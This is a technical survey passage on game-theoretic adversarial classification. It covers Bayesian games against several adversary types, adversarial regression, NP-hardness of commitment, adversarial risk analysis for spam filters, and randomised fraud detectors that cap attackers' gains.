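The meaning of an average error rate depends on whether the classifier faces many opponents or just one. A lender with thousands of applicants should expect 6% of its decisions to be wrong if the prior is right. When a system faces a single opponent of unknown type, its error rate will be either 0% or 20%, and 6% is the average of the two weighted by the prior.

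### The equilibrium version

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium uses the same prior but lets neither side see the other's choice. Write a_k for the response that type k has prepared. The two conditions are

w* minimises Σ p_k · R(w; a_k), with every a_k held fixed

a_k = BR_k(w*) for every type k

In the Bayesian Stackelberg problem, the responses change as the learner considers different classifiers. Here they stay as they are.

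For the two budgets, the equilibrium thresholds run from 0.58 to 0.6. If applicants expect a threshold t between 0.5 and 0.6, everyone who starts below t but can reach it ends up at exactly t. The qualified people in this group make up t − 0.5 of the population, and the unqualified make up 0.66 − t. The unqualified are the majority until t reaches 0.58, and below that point a lender who takes the applicants' scores as given wants to raise the threshold slightly and refuse the whole group. Above 0.6, some qualified applicants with small budgets can't reach the threshold and stay where they are, so the lender would want to lower it to 0.5 to accept them.

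The average error at these equilibria is between 6% and 8%. Committing to 0.6 ensures an error of 6%, while under simultaneous play the two sides could reach any of these equilibria.

### Regression with a prior over the adversary's priorities

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, put a prior on the adversary's goal in a game where the learner predicts a number. A data provider wants the prediction for his data point x to be z, and he minimises

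c · (w·x′ − z)² + ‖x′ − x‖²

The weight c gives the importance he attaches to his target relative to the effort of changing the data. He knows c, and the learner knows only its distribution q. His best response is

x′ = x − w · c(w·x − z) / (1 + c‖w‖²)

As in the least-squares game with a known adversary, the prediction becomes a weighted average of w·x and z, where z has c‖w‖² times the weight of w·x. Suppose ‖w‖² = 1, the model would rate a wine 5, and the seller wants an 8. If c is equally likely to be 1/3 or 3, the seller closes either a quarter or three quarters of the gap, so the rating becomes 5.75 or 7.25, with an average of 6.5. A learner that used the mean of c, 5/3, would expect 6.875. It would overestimate the average manipulation and ignore the 1.5-point difference between the two kinds of seller.

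A learner can correct for an average shift, but not for a difference between sellers it can't tell apart. Smaller weights reduce this difference. With ‖w‖² = 0.1 and the same original rating, the two results are only 0.6 points apart. Uncertainty about the adversary is therefore another reason to keep the weights small, besides the usual one of avoiding overfitting.

Großhans and colleagues give conditions under which this game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, and they compare the equilibrium model in experiments with the Nash model, the minimax model and ordinary linear regression. Their uniqueness conditions cover only quadratic costs. In *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) say that the algorithm Großhans and colleagues use to find the equilibrium is a heuristic with no proof of convergence, and they set out to improve on both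 limitations.

Guo and colleagues allow any smooth costs that are convex in each side's own choice, such as the logistic loss. They stack the slope of the learner's cost and the slopes of the adversary's costs, one for each value of c, into a single mapping T. An equilibrium is a point where no permitted move goes downhill for the side that makes it. There is only one if T is strictly monotone, meaning that for any two different points β and β′,

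the inner product of T(β) − T(β′) with β − β′ is positive, averaged over the prior

and the sets of options are closed, convex and bounded. If each side chooses just one number, this holds when

4AD > (B + C)²

where A and D are the curvatures of each side's cost in its own choice, B is how fast the learner's slope changes with the adversary's choice, and C is how fast the adversary's slope changes with the learner's. Each side's own cost must curve strongly enough to outweigh its reaction to the other. In a zero-sum game, B and C cancel and the condition is easy to meet. The minimum regularisation strength in the Nash prediction game had the same purpose.

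If the prior covers K adversary types, the equilibrium consists of one weight vector and K altered copies of the training data. With 50 features, 500 training examples and 10 types, there are 250,050 unknowns. At each step, Guo and colleagues' algorithm draws one type at random from the prior and updates only the learner's weights and that type's copy of the data, so the work per step doesn't grow with the number of types. If T satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

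For a quadratic adversary, they propose a simpler method, which inserts his best response into the learner's cost:

min over w of E_q[Σ aᵢ · loss(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ)] + regulariser, with x′ᵢ given by the formula above

This is the Bayesian Stackelberg objective, because x′ᵢ changes with w, although Guo and colleagues present it as a way to compute the Bayesian equilibrium. One data point shows the difference. Let x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, let c be 1 with certainty, and let the learner's loss be its squared error plus w². The best commitment is w ≈ 0.40, with a loss of 0.589. The equilibrium is at w ≈ 0.49, with a loss of 0.605. Without the penalty on w, the learner's best reply to x′ is w = 1/x′ and the adversary's reply is x′ = 1/(1 + w²). Together they require w = 1 + w², which no real number satisfies, so the game has no equilibrium, although the best commitment is still w = 1.

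The Stackelberg objective is the more useful of the two for a learner who has to deploy a visible model. It isn't convex, so gradient steps may end at a local optimum. The change of variables that gives a global optimum for a single known adversary doesn't help here, because it depends on c and would have to be different for each type.

### What the regression experiments compared

Naveiro and Ríos Insua tested the regression game with c known to the learner. They used quality ratings of 4,898 white wines and a simulated rival that tried to push every rating down to 0. As c rose, the error of ordinary regularised regression increased, while the error of a learner that anticipated the attack stayed almost constant.

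Guo and colleagues added uncertainty about the adversary's weights in an experiment on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails with word frequencies as features. They treated the spam label as a number to predict. In each of ten repetitions, they trained on 500 emails and tested on 500 others, with 500 random draws of the adversary's weights from a Gaussian, gamma or lognormal prior. They compared four models: the one that minimises the objective above, Großhans and colleagues' algorithm, ordinary regularised regression, and a Nash model that replaces the prior with its mean. Ordinary regression and the Nash model had fairly low errors when the prior's variance was small, but when it was large, both did badly and the model that minimises the objective did best.

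This pattern is expected because the test drew the adversary's weights from the same prior that the learner used in training. The experiment shows how much a correct prior helps, but not how often an operator will have one. The simulated adversary also altered the test emails in response to a model fitted to the test set, not in response to the model under test, so the reported errors do not measure the strategic risk of the deployed weights.

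With quadratic costs, each adversary type has a single best response. With other costs, a type may have several, and the prior over types doesn't determine which one the adversary picks. *Countering adversarial evasion* (2025) trains regression models on the pessimistic assumption that the adversary picks the one worst for the learner.

### Why several types make commitment hard

When the learner sets a single threshold, adding adversary types hardly makes the best choice harder to compute, since the learner only has to find a percentile. Adding types makes the computation much harder when the learner's choice has many parts. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best randomised commitment is NP-hard when the follower may be one of several types.

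A hypothetical audit problem shows where the difficulty comes from. A lender can check one document per application and publishes the probability of checking each kind. Type A applicants can forge payslips, type B bank statements, and type C references. An applicant who gains g from an undetected forgery and loses ℓ if caught won't forge once the probability of a check reaches g/(g + ℓ).

| Type | Share of applicants | Probability of a check that deters |
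|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.6 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 |
| C | 30% | 0.5 |

The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the lender can't deter everyone. If it starts with the largest type, it checks payslips with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is too little to deter either of the other types, so 60% of applicants still forge. If it ignores payslips and checks each of the other two documents half the time, only 40% forge. In general, among the sets of types whose required probabilities sum to at most 1, the lender must choose the one with the largest total share of applicants. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, even though each type here has only two options.

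The same kind of problem is easy with a single type. For each response the adversary could make, the learner finds the best probabilities among those that make that response optimal for the adversary, then compares the results. Each search is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that can be solved quickly. With K types and J possible responses each, the learner would have to solve a linear program for each of the J^K combinations of responses. For 20 types with three responses each, that is about 3.5 billion.

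DOBSS, an algorithm that Paruchuri, Pearce and others published in 2008, puts all the combinations into one integer program. Its variables include the learner's probabilities x and, for each type k and response j, a switch n_kj that is 1 if type k plays j and 0 otherwise. Exactly one switch per type is on. Let U_k(x, j) be the expected payoff of type k from response j, let v_k be the best payoff that type can get, and let M be a very large number. The program requires

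0 ≤ v_k − U_k(x, j) ≤ M · (1 − n_kj)

The left inequality makes v_k at least as large as the payoff of every response. If n_kj is 1, the right side is 0 and v_k must equal U_k(x, j), so a type can only play a response that is best for it. If n_kj is 0, the right side is so large that the right inequality always holds. The learner's expected payoff contains products of probabilities and switches, and DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable and a few linear constraints.

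The 20 types with three responses now need 60 switches. A standard solver fixes some of them, calculates the best result that the remaining choices could give, and discards every combination with those fixed values if that result is worse than a solution it already has. This is often fast, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of types. The solver can also set the switches in the learner's favour when a type is indifferent between responses, so its answer assumes that ties are broken that way.

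DOBSS needs a finite list of choices for both sides, so it can train a linear classifier with real-valued weights only if the learner restricts itself to a list of candidates. A learner that uses gradient descent can instead compute the response of each type, or of a few types drawn from the prior, and average the resulting gradients. This handles many types but guarantees at most a local optimum. Naveiro and Ríos Insua name Bayesian Stackelberg games as a future use of their gradient methods.

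Some games have enough structure to avoid this hardness. Guo and colleagues mention two-player zero-sum Bayesian games with a finite prior as an example, and their own algorithm relies on monotonicity. For attack detection, *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) describes equilibrium classifiers with a formula that avoids enumerating every possible feature vector.

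### Simulating an attacker one doesn't know

Adversarial risk analysis starts from the same uncertainty but treats the problem as a decision by the defender alone. She doesn't look for an equilibrium. She works out how likely each attack is, then chooses the defence with the highest expected utility. Rios Insua and colleagues describe the procedure for several kinds of attack. For a spam filter, where the attacker can change spam but not legitimate mail, it has these steps:

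1. For a spam message x, list the versions x′ that the spammer could send instead.
2. Draw at random a utility function for him and his own estimate of the chance that the filter blocks each version. The distributions express what the defender believes about him.
3. Find the version with the highest expected utility for that draw.
4. Repeat many times. The share of draws in which x′ comes out best estimates P(x → x′), the probability that he turns x into x′.
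5. For each message that arrives, add up the probabilities of all the originals it could have come from, and choose the label with the highest expected utility for the defender.

The sum in the fifth step is the one Dalvi and colleagues used, except that each original x is weighted by P(x → x′). Their filter could calculate the spammer's choice exactly, so each of these probabilities was 0 or 1.

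In an invented example, a spammer gains 1 from a delivered message and loses 0.2 if he adds a word that is common in legitimate mail. He thinks the filter blocks the unaltered message with probability 0.9, so sending it is worth 0.1 to him. The defender doesn't know the spammer's estimate, q, of the probability that the altered message is blocked, and models q as uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 1. Sending the altered message is worth 1 − q − 0.2 to the spammer, so he adds the word if this is more than 0.1, which means q < 0.7. The defender therefore expects him to add the word with probability (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 62.5%.

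Now a message with the extra word arrives. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that 2% of legitimate mail looks like this message. Without any manipulation, 0.2% of spam looks like it too, and another 5% would if the spammer added the word. An ordinary filter calculates the probability of spam as 0.2/(0.2 + 2), or 9%. A defender who assigns the attack a probability of 0.625 replaces 0.2 with 0.2 + 0.625 × 5 = 3.325 and gets 62%. If she were certain of the attack, she would get 72%.

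Rios Insua and colleagues applied the method to the one-word attack that had cut their naive Bayes filter's accuracy to 76.1%. The new filter missed 17.7% of spam and blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. Its accuracy was 91.9%, higher than naive Bayes had reached on unaltered mail. They report that naive Bayes blocked 68% of legitimate mail, which is incompatible with its accuracy in this collection. They probably meant 6.8%, which would fit. Either way, the new filter blocked less legitimate mail.

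The comparison is between a filter that anticipates attacks and one that doesn't. Neither is built on a game that assumes common knowledge, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from dropping that assumption.

### The dispute over common knowledge

Rios Insua and colleagues object to game theory mainly because it assumes the players know things they don't. Harsanyi's games with types, introduced in 1967, drop the assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs, but their standard form still assumes that both sides know the prior from which the types are drawn, and that each knows the other knows it. A spammer and an email provider have never agreed on such a prior. Rios Insua and colleagues also cite Ekin and others (2019), who found that solutions based on a single estimate of the attacker's preferences were unstable when that estimate changed slightly.

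Kadane and Larkey raised an early version of the objection in 1982, when they proposed that each player should maximise expected utility given subjective probabilities for what the other will do. Harsanyi replied that this ignored information, because if the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, only some beliefs about the opponent's move are sensible, and equilibrium theory works out which ones. Game theorists can also weaken the common prior without giving up the framework. Guo and colleagues mention a construction by Mertens and Zamir (1985) in which a player's type can include beliefs about the other's beliefs.

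For a deployed classifier that the adversary can observe, much less is at stake than the argument suggests. He sees w and responds to it, so he has no need to know the learner's prior or even to know that it has one. The learner's prior can be a private opinion. Adversarial risk analysis then tells the defender to choose d to maximise

the sum over attacks a of P(a | d) · (her expected utility from d and a)

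where P(a | d) is the probability, under her beliefs, that a is the attacker's best response to d. Grouping the possible attackers by type turns this into the Bayesian Stackelberg objective. The objection to point estimates likewise applies to games with a single known adversary and not to games with a prior over several.

The two approaches differ when the attacker acts without seeing the classifier. The defender then needs a distribution over what the attacker believes she will do, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues have the defender model these beliefs level by level until she has no further information, then use a non-informative distribution, which is meant to favour no possibility. An equilibrium instead avoids the regress by requiring every player's expectations to be correct. The first solution depends on the level at which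 the defender stops, and the second requires a shared understanding that an anonymous fraudster may not have. Both are hard to justify for a new opponent, but after many rounds against the same attacker, his past behaviour is better evidence than either.

### Where the prior comes from

Records of past incidents are the most direct source. If investigators can assign each case to a type, a simple way to combine the counts with an initial opinion is a Dirichlet prior, which treats the opinion as if it were a number of earlier cases. Rios Insua and colleagues use it to track which of several models an opponent follows. With initial counts α_k and n_k new cases of type k, the updated probability is

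p_k = (α_k + n_k) / (the sum of all α's and n's)

Suppose the lender with two kinds of applicant gives its 70/30 estimate the same weight as ten observed cases, 7 with the smaller budget and 3 with the larger. It then investigates 40 applicants chosen at random and finds that 16 have the smaller budget and 24 the larger. The probability of the smaller budget becomes (7 + 16)/50 = 46%, and that of the larger becomes (3 + 24)/50 = 54%. Since more than half of the applicants now appear to have the larger budget, the best threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

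Most incident records contain only the people who were caught, so they aren't random samples. If the lender detects 10% of manipulation by applicants with the smaller budget and 40% by those with the larger one, and both groups manipulate equally often, a true split of 70/30 appears in the records as 37/63. Dividing each count by its detection rate corrects this, but only if the lender knows the rates, and it can't recover attackers who are never caught, because their rate is zero. The records also depend on the classifier in use at the time. Some applicants who didn't manipulate under that classifier would do so under a stricter one, and only a new deployment reveals them.

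Experiments avoid the bias that comes from sampling only detected adversaries. The random payments in Björkegren and colleagues' Kenyan experiment produced both an average cost and a distribution over types, but that distribution suits a lender's ordinary customers better than organised fraud.

The defender has to rely on expert judgement about attackers who don't take part in experiments. Rios Insua and colleagues break the question into what the attacker wants, what he knows and what he can change, and recommend a security assessment to find out which parts of the system he can reach. Each of these is easier to judge than the probability of an attack. An expert may not know how often a fraudster will split a payment into five, but may have a fair idea of what a stolen card number costs and how long it stays usable. The simulation then turns these judgements into probabilities of attacks.

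When experts have no opinion, a uniform distribution is still not neutral, because the result depends on the quantity to which the learner applies it. Suppose the lender knows only that applicants' budgets lie between 0.1 and 0.4. If it treats all budgets in this range as equally likely, the median budget is 0.25 and the best threshold is 0.75. The lender could instead describe applicants by their cost per unit of score. If acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, the same range corresponds to unit costs between 2.5 and 10. Treating all of these costs as equally likely gives a median cost of 6.25, a median budget of 0.16 and a best threshold of 0.66.

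## Detecting several attacker types with randomised thresholds

Finding the best commitment against several attacker types is NP-hard in general, but it is easy when the learner loses exactly what each attacker gains. Roussillon and Loiseau use this to train a detector that caps the average gain of every type on the learner's list, whichever attack that type chooses. The detector has to randomise its decisions, so it may treat two identical payments differently.

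### A cap on each type's gain

In this model, a case is an attack with probability p_a. Legitimate cases follow a distribution P₀ that doesn't depend on the classifier. An attacker has one of m types, with prior probabilities p_1 to p_m, and can send any input v from a finite set V. Type i gains U_i^u(v) if the attack goes undetected and loses U_i^d(v) if the classifier detects it. The learner loses whatever the attacker gains, and also loses C_fa(v) each time it flags a legitimate case v. The learner may use any rule that marks each input as an attack or as legitimate. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible inputs and about 2 to the power of a million possible rules.

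The learner may also pick a rule at random. An attacker who sends v cares only about π(v), the total probability of the rules that flag v, so the learner can choose π(v) directly. Type i then expects to gain

U_i^u(v) − π(v) · (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v))

To keep this gain at or below a cap G_i, the learner needs

π(v) ≥ (U_i^u(v) − G_i) / (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v))

as long as attackers prefer to go undetected, which makes the denominator positive. The condition must hold for every type. Since flagging more often than necessary only adds false alarms, the learner uses the smallest probability that satisfies all of the conditions:

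π_G(v) = max{0, max_i (U_i^u(v) − G_i) / (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v))}

To apply this, the learner draws a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags v if π_G(v) is at least t. It therefore flags v with probability π_G(v), and needs only one random number instead of a probability distribution over all those rules.

### Two kinds of fraudster

Suppose a bank sees only the amount A of each card payment. Both types of fraudster gain A if undetected. If caught, type 1 loses nothing and type 2 loses A. Suppose for now that the caps on their expected gains are 50 for type 1 and 20 for type 2. The first cap requires a detection probability of at least (A − 50)/A, and the second requires at least (A − 20)/(2A).

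| Amount | Needed for type 1 | Needed for type 2 | Detection probability | Type 1's average gain | Type 2's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 50 | −900 |

Type 2's cap sets the detection probability for amounts between 20 and 80, and type 1's cap sets it above 80. Type 1 can get at most 50 on average, which he gets from any payment of 80 or more. Type 2 can get at most 20.

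Each draw of t gives an ordinary cut-off. If t is 0.3, the bank flags payments of 50 or more, and if t is 0.5, it flags payments of 100 or more. A fixed cut-off that enforced both caps would have to flag every payment above 20. The random rule lets through three quarters of payments of 40 and half of payments of 100, which spares many honest customers from being flagged.

### Choosing the caps

Low caps limit what attackers gain but cause more false alarms. The learner therefore picks the caps that maximise

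payoff(G) = −p_a · Σ p_i G_i − (1 − p_a) · Σ_v C_fa(v) P₀(v) π_G(v)

This is the Bayesian objective with attackers' gains and false-alarm costs in place of error rates. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that no other detection rule has a better worst-case payoff. For any rule π, if G_i is the most that type i can gain against it, then π must flag every input at least as often as π_G does. Switching from π to π_G therefore doesn't raise any type's best gain or add false alarms.

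The best caps and detection probabilities solve a linear program:

maximise −p_a · Σ p_i G_i − (1 − p_a) · Σ_v C_fa(v) P₀(v) π_v

subject to G_i ≥ U_i^u(v) − π_v · (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v)) for every i and v

and 0 ≤ π_v ≤ 1 for every v

(The paper prints only the upper limit on π_v. Without the lower one, the program could use negative probabilities to earn money from false alarms.)

The audit problem with forged documents was hard because the lender wanted to minimise the number of forgers, while each forger wanted to maximise its own gain. The lender's loss therefore jumped whenever a type switched between forging and not forging. Here the learner's loss from a type equals that type's gain, which changes gradually with the detection probabilities. If several attacks are equally good for a type, they cause the learner the same loss, so the learner doesn't need to predict which one the type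 will choose.

The learner uses the prior only to choose the caps. If it overestimates how common type 2 is, it will choose poor caps and lose money on average, but each cap will still hold. A Bayesian threshold that minimises average error does not protect the learner in this way when a neglected type appears.

### Training from a sample

The linear program needs a variable for every possible input, and the number of possible inputs doubles with each added yes-or-no feature. It also requires P₀, which the learner rarely knows. Roussillon and Loiseau replace the true payoff with its average over N labelled cases. An attack of type i contributes −G_i, and a legitimate case v contributes −C_fa(v) · π_G(v). (The paper's formula for these terms omits the minus signs.) The size of the resulting linear program depends on N, and the learner does not need to estimate P₀.

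The method uses the training data on attacks only to estimate how common each attacker type is. It predicts future attacks from the payoffs U_i^u and U_i^d, not from what past attacks looked like. An unrepresentative sample therefore leads the method to choose the wrong caps, but it can't cause a chosen cap to fail.

Their Theorem 2 concerns the probability p_N that every solution of the sampled problem is also an optimal solution of the true one. It states that

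limsup as N → ∞ of (1/N) · log(1 − p_N) < 0

The probability of missing the exact optimum therefore eventually falls at least as fast as e^(−cN) for some positive c. The theorem doesn't specify c, which can be arbitrarily small, so the learner can't tell in advance how many examples are enough. If the failure probability were exactly e^(−cN), a learner with 1,000 examples would miss the optimum less than once in 20,000 times when c is 0.01, but 99% of the time when c is 0.00001. A standard result does guarantee that the expected shortfall in payoff shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

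Simulations suggest that getting a nearly optimal payoff requires far fewer examples than finding the exact optimum. In an artificial fraud game with 25,692 possible amounts, training on 5,000 examples came close to the best payoff on average, though in most settings it found the exact optimum only about a fifth of the time. In a second game, with random payoffs, four attacker types and 2^19 possible inputs, training never found the exact optimum, but 100 examples were enough for a nearly optimal payoff.

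The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flags anything does almost as well as the best possible one. In that game, a tenth of cases are attacks and none gains more than 20, so never flagging anything loses about 2 per case. If the four types are equally common, a rough calculation puts the best possible loss at about 1.97, which is less than 2% lower.

### The card-fraud illustration

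Roussillon and Loiseau also trained the detector on 284,807 payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They used only each payment's amount and assumed a single type of fraudster, who gains A if undetected and nothing if caught. Blocking a legitimate payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of that payment's amount.

The detector flags a €700 payment with probability of about 0.9 at ℓ = 0.006, where wrongly blocking it costs €4.20, and about 0.1 at ℓ = 0.074, where wrongly blocking it costs €51.80. Since the detection probability is 1 − G/A, the corresponding caps G are roughly €70 and €630.

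The payoff formula explains the difference. Raising the cap by €1 costs the bank p_a in extra theft and saves (1 − p_a) · ℓ for the share of legitimate payments above the cap. The best cap is therefore the amount that this share of legitimate payments exceeds:

p_a / ((1 − p_a) · ℓ)

The share is 29% for the lower false-alarm cost and 2.3% for the higher one. If ℓ is below about 0.0017, the formula exceeds 100%, and the bank does best to block every payment. Roussillon and Loiseau found this outcome at ℓ = 0.001 in their artificial fraud game.

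The stricter detector would refuse half of all legitimate payments of €140, so no bank could run it. Roussillon and Loiseau say they chose the payoffs for illustration, not practical use. They also replaced the recorded frauds with a simulated fraudster, so the experiment doesn't show how real fraudsters would respond.

### Learning while attackers respond

A learner without past data can adjust the caps as cases arrive. After an attack of type i in round t, it lowers G_i by 1/√t. After a legitimate case v that had some chance of being flagged, it raises the cap G_i that determined π_G(v). The increase is 1/√t times C_fa(v) / (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v)). After each case, the learner needs to find out whether it was an attack and, if so, of which type, even when the detector missed it.

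If attackers best-respond to the current detection probabilities in each round, the Stackelberg regret after T rounds is at most

D²√T / 2 + (√T − 1/2) · L²

Here D is the distance between the highest and lowest possible lists of caps, and L is the larger of 1 and the highest value of C_fa(v) / (U_i^u(v) + U_i^d(v)). Neither depends on the number of possible inputs. If a learner adjusted each π(v) separately, D² in its bound would equal the number of possible inputs, which is about a million for 20 yes-or-no features.

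In simulations of the game with random payoffs, the regret after 50,000 rounds was below 5,000, or 0.1 per round. The bound was at least 150,000, or 3 per round. This is more than the learner would lose by never flagging anything, so the bound is not a useful guarantee at that point. The measured regret grew with the number of attacker types but not noticeably with the number of features.

### What breaks the cap

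The cap on the attacker's gain limits the learner's loss only if the loss is a fixed multiple of the gain. Suppose the bank in the two-fraudster example also pays 100 in fees for every fraud it misses. Type 1 is indifferent between stealing 80 and stealing 1,000. The bank misses 62.5% of the smaller thefts and 5% of the larger ones, so its average fee per attempt is 62.50 if he steals 80 and 5 if he steals 1,000. For the same reason, the cap doesn't limit the detector's error rate on a type. For example, the detector never catches a type 2 fraudster who sticks to payments of 20.

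A mistake about the payoffs can do more damage. If type 1 keeps half the money even when caught, perhaps because the bank reacts too slowly, he expects to gain 525 rather than 50 from a payment of 1,000, and his expected gain keeps rising with the amount. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies the one-type game that Roussillon and Loiseau extend, and assumes that a detected attacker keeps his whole reward but incurs a fixed penalty. That assumption fits a malicious app that earns money until the store removes it, but not a payment that the bank blocks, so the learner needs to know which case applies.

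It is safer to assume that attackers can send any input. If a real attacker has fewer options, the cap still holds, but the learner raises more false alarms than necessary. The payoff U_i^u(v) can also include the effort of producing v. But if that effort depends on what the attacker started with, as it does when a spammer edits an existing message, each starting point needs its own attacker type. The number of caps to learn could then become very large.

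### More than one try

The cap applies to a single attempt. If the detector catches an attack with probability 0.9 and draws a new threshold each time, an attacker who makes seven independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52. In the two-fraudster example, a fraudster can avoid detection entirely by making payments of 20, which the bank never flags. A hundred of these payments bring in 2,000. The bank could treat a day's spending on a card as a single case, so that the cap applies to the daily total.

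Closing an account after the first detection also helps. The attacker's first try then either works or ends his campaign, so his chance of any success stays at 0.1 unless he can open new accounts. With six more accounts, it is 0.52 again. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) calculates the chance that at least one campaign gets through undetected, allowing for many attackers at once and for attackers who return after being caught. That chance matters more than an average gain if a single intrusion can cause a disaster.

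Dritsoula and colleagues suggest interpreting the detection penalty as the value of the future attacks the attacker gives up. A learner could include this value in U_i^d, but it depends on how well the detector will catch those attacks, so the payoff would no longer be known before training.

The learner could instead keep the same random draw for repeated inputs. *ADS-C* (2026), a defence against people who copy a classifier by querying it, always gives the same answer to the same input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. But a fraudster whose payment of 100 fails can try 99 next. If the bank makes a separate draw for each amount, every small change gives the fraudster another chance to get through. If it uses one threshold for all amounts, the fraudster can locate a threshold between 20 and 1,000 to within 1 using about ten test payments.

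The learner can publish π_G but has to keep each draw secret, because an attacker who knows the threshold can take an amount just below it. If payments can't exceed 1,000, this gives type 1 an average of about 190 per attempt, against a cap of 50. By contrast, the earlier *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) showed that revealing each draw can lower a learner's regret.

### When randomising helps

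Earlier work had proposed random thresholds for detectors. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, observe that a fixed threshold lets a rational attacker place his attacks just below it, and they analyse a game that need not be zero-sum. They take the classifier's score as given, whereas Dritsoula and colleagues allow any classifier and prove that the defender needs only thresholds on the attacker's reward. Roussillon and Loiseau show that, with several types and more general payoffs, the quantity to threshold is π_G.

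*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) extends the Nash prediction game. The learner and the data generator each choose the parameters of a probability distribution and draw their move from it. This restricts the learner to one family of classifiers, whereas in the detection games the payoffs determine the classifier's form.

Randomising also helps in the earlier spam example, where lowering a score by one point costs a spammer 1 and a delivered message is worth 2. A provider that chooses between thresholds of 3 and 5 by coin toss misclassifies 15% of mail, compared with at least 20% for any fixed threshold. Spammers can still lower their scores to 5, but this now gets them through only half the time, so fewer of them do so.

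The filter does better still with a gradual rule. Suppose it delivers all mail with a score up to 4, none above 6, and a share in between that falls steadily from 100% to 0%. Lowering a score by one point then raises the chance of delivery by at most one half. That increase is worth at most 1 to a spammer, and lowering the score costs him 1, so no spammer gains by changing his message. The filter misclassifies 5% of mail.

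Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, define a classifier's efficiency as its accuracy minus the cost to qualified people of raising their scores. They prove that when agents have a single feature, and for a broad class of cost functions, the most efficient randomised classifier gives nobody a reason to change that feature.

The gain in the spam example depends on spammers losing some payoff for each point they lower their scores. If they could lower their scores by up to 2 points without any loss, no random rule would bring the error below 20%. Spammers could give each spam message between 5 and 7 the same score as a legitimate message between 3 and 5, and the filter would have to treat the two alike.

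Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, study when randomising helps, for any number of features. The best random classifier can't be worse than the best fixed one, because the learner may put all the probability on a single classifier. They also state that the best random classifier is strictly better if the best fixed classifier makes some errors and two equally good classifiers have no best response in common, as with the thresholds of 3 and 5. Their proof of this assumes that an agent's best response is the one that causes the learner the most errors. That is true of spammers but not of creditworthy applicants, whose efforts can correct the lender's mistakes.

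The gradual filter is hard to stick to. Once no spammer changes his mail, the provider could switch to a fixed threshold of 5 and classify everything it has received without error. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation to switch exists whenever a random classifier is more accurate than every fixed one. It doesn't arise in equilibrium in Roussillon and Loiseau's game, because the attackers randomise too. In the card-fraud game, the fraudster picks amounts above the cap in the same proportions as honest customers do, so the bank gains nothing by flagging any amount more or less often.

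Braverman and Garg point out that the law may also require identical decisions for applicants with identical features. They suggest making the features noisier, for example by restricting what a university may know about its applicants, and then applying a fixed threshold. In some of their examples, this improves accuracy and also evens out error rates between groups whose members find it easier or harder to raise their scores. An institution can keep to such a rule more easily because it never receives the withheld information.

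## Guarding against every cost function in a set

A learner needs evidence to form a prior over adversary types, and it may have none before deploying its first classifier. It may also get only one attempt, so it can't release a trial classifier to see how people respond. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld mention financial regulation, where repeated changes may be too costly or impossible, and conservation, where one bad round could do great harm. The learner can still list the cost functions it considers plausible, without assigning them probabilities, and look for the minimax classifier, which has the smallest worst-case error over this *uncertainty set*.

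### Why one good guess is not enough

The simpler approach is to train on a single best guess of the cost function. Theorem 3.1 of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld shows that no wrong guess is close enough to be safe on all data. Take any two costs with different cost matrices, and any number ε from 0 to 1/2. Some distribution of cases then has these properties:

- For each of the two costs, some linear classifier makes no errors.
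- Every classifier that makes no errors under the first cost has an error rate of ε under the second.
- Every classifier that makes no errors under the second cost has an error rate of 1 − ε under the first.

(The printed theorem has "second" in place of the last "first", which would give the same classifier two different error rates under the same cost. The appendix repeats the slip, but the proof there establishes the version above.)

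The proof uses a case in which all the qualified people are just on one side of a boundary and all the unqualified people are just on the other. In the lending example, suppose everyone who would repay has a score of 5.02 and everyone who would default has 4.98. If applicants can climb 2 points, a perfect threshold must be above 6.98 and no higher than 7.02. If they can climb only 1.9, it must be above 6.88 and no higher than 6.92. A lender who expects 2 points and sets the threshold at 7 therefore refuses every good applicant if they can actually climb only 1.9. If the lender instead expects 1.9 and chooses 6.9, but applicants can climb 2, everyone who would default is accepted.

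The smaller the mistake about costs, the closer together the two groups must be for this to happen. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, as in the original example, mistaking a reach of 1.9 for 2 adds only 1 percentage point of error. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every dataset, but a slightly wrong cost function may do little harm on a particular one.

Deliberately underestimating costs is also risky for the lender. The lender would expect people to raise their scores more than they can, and would set the threshold too high for good applicants to reach.

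### How far people can push a score

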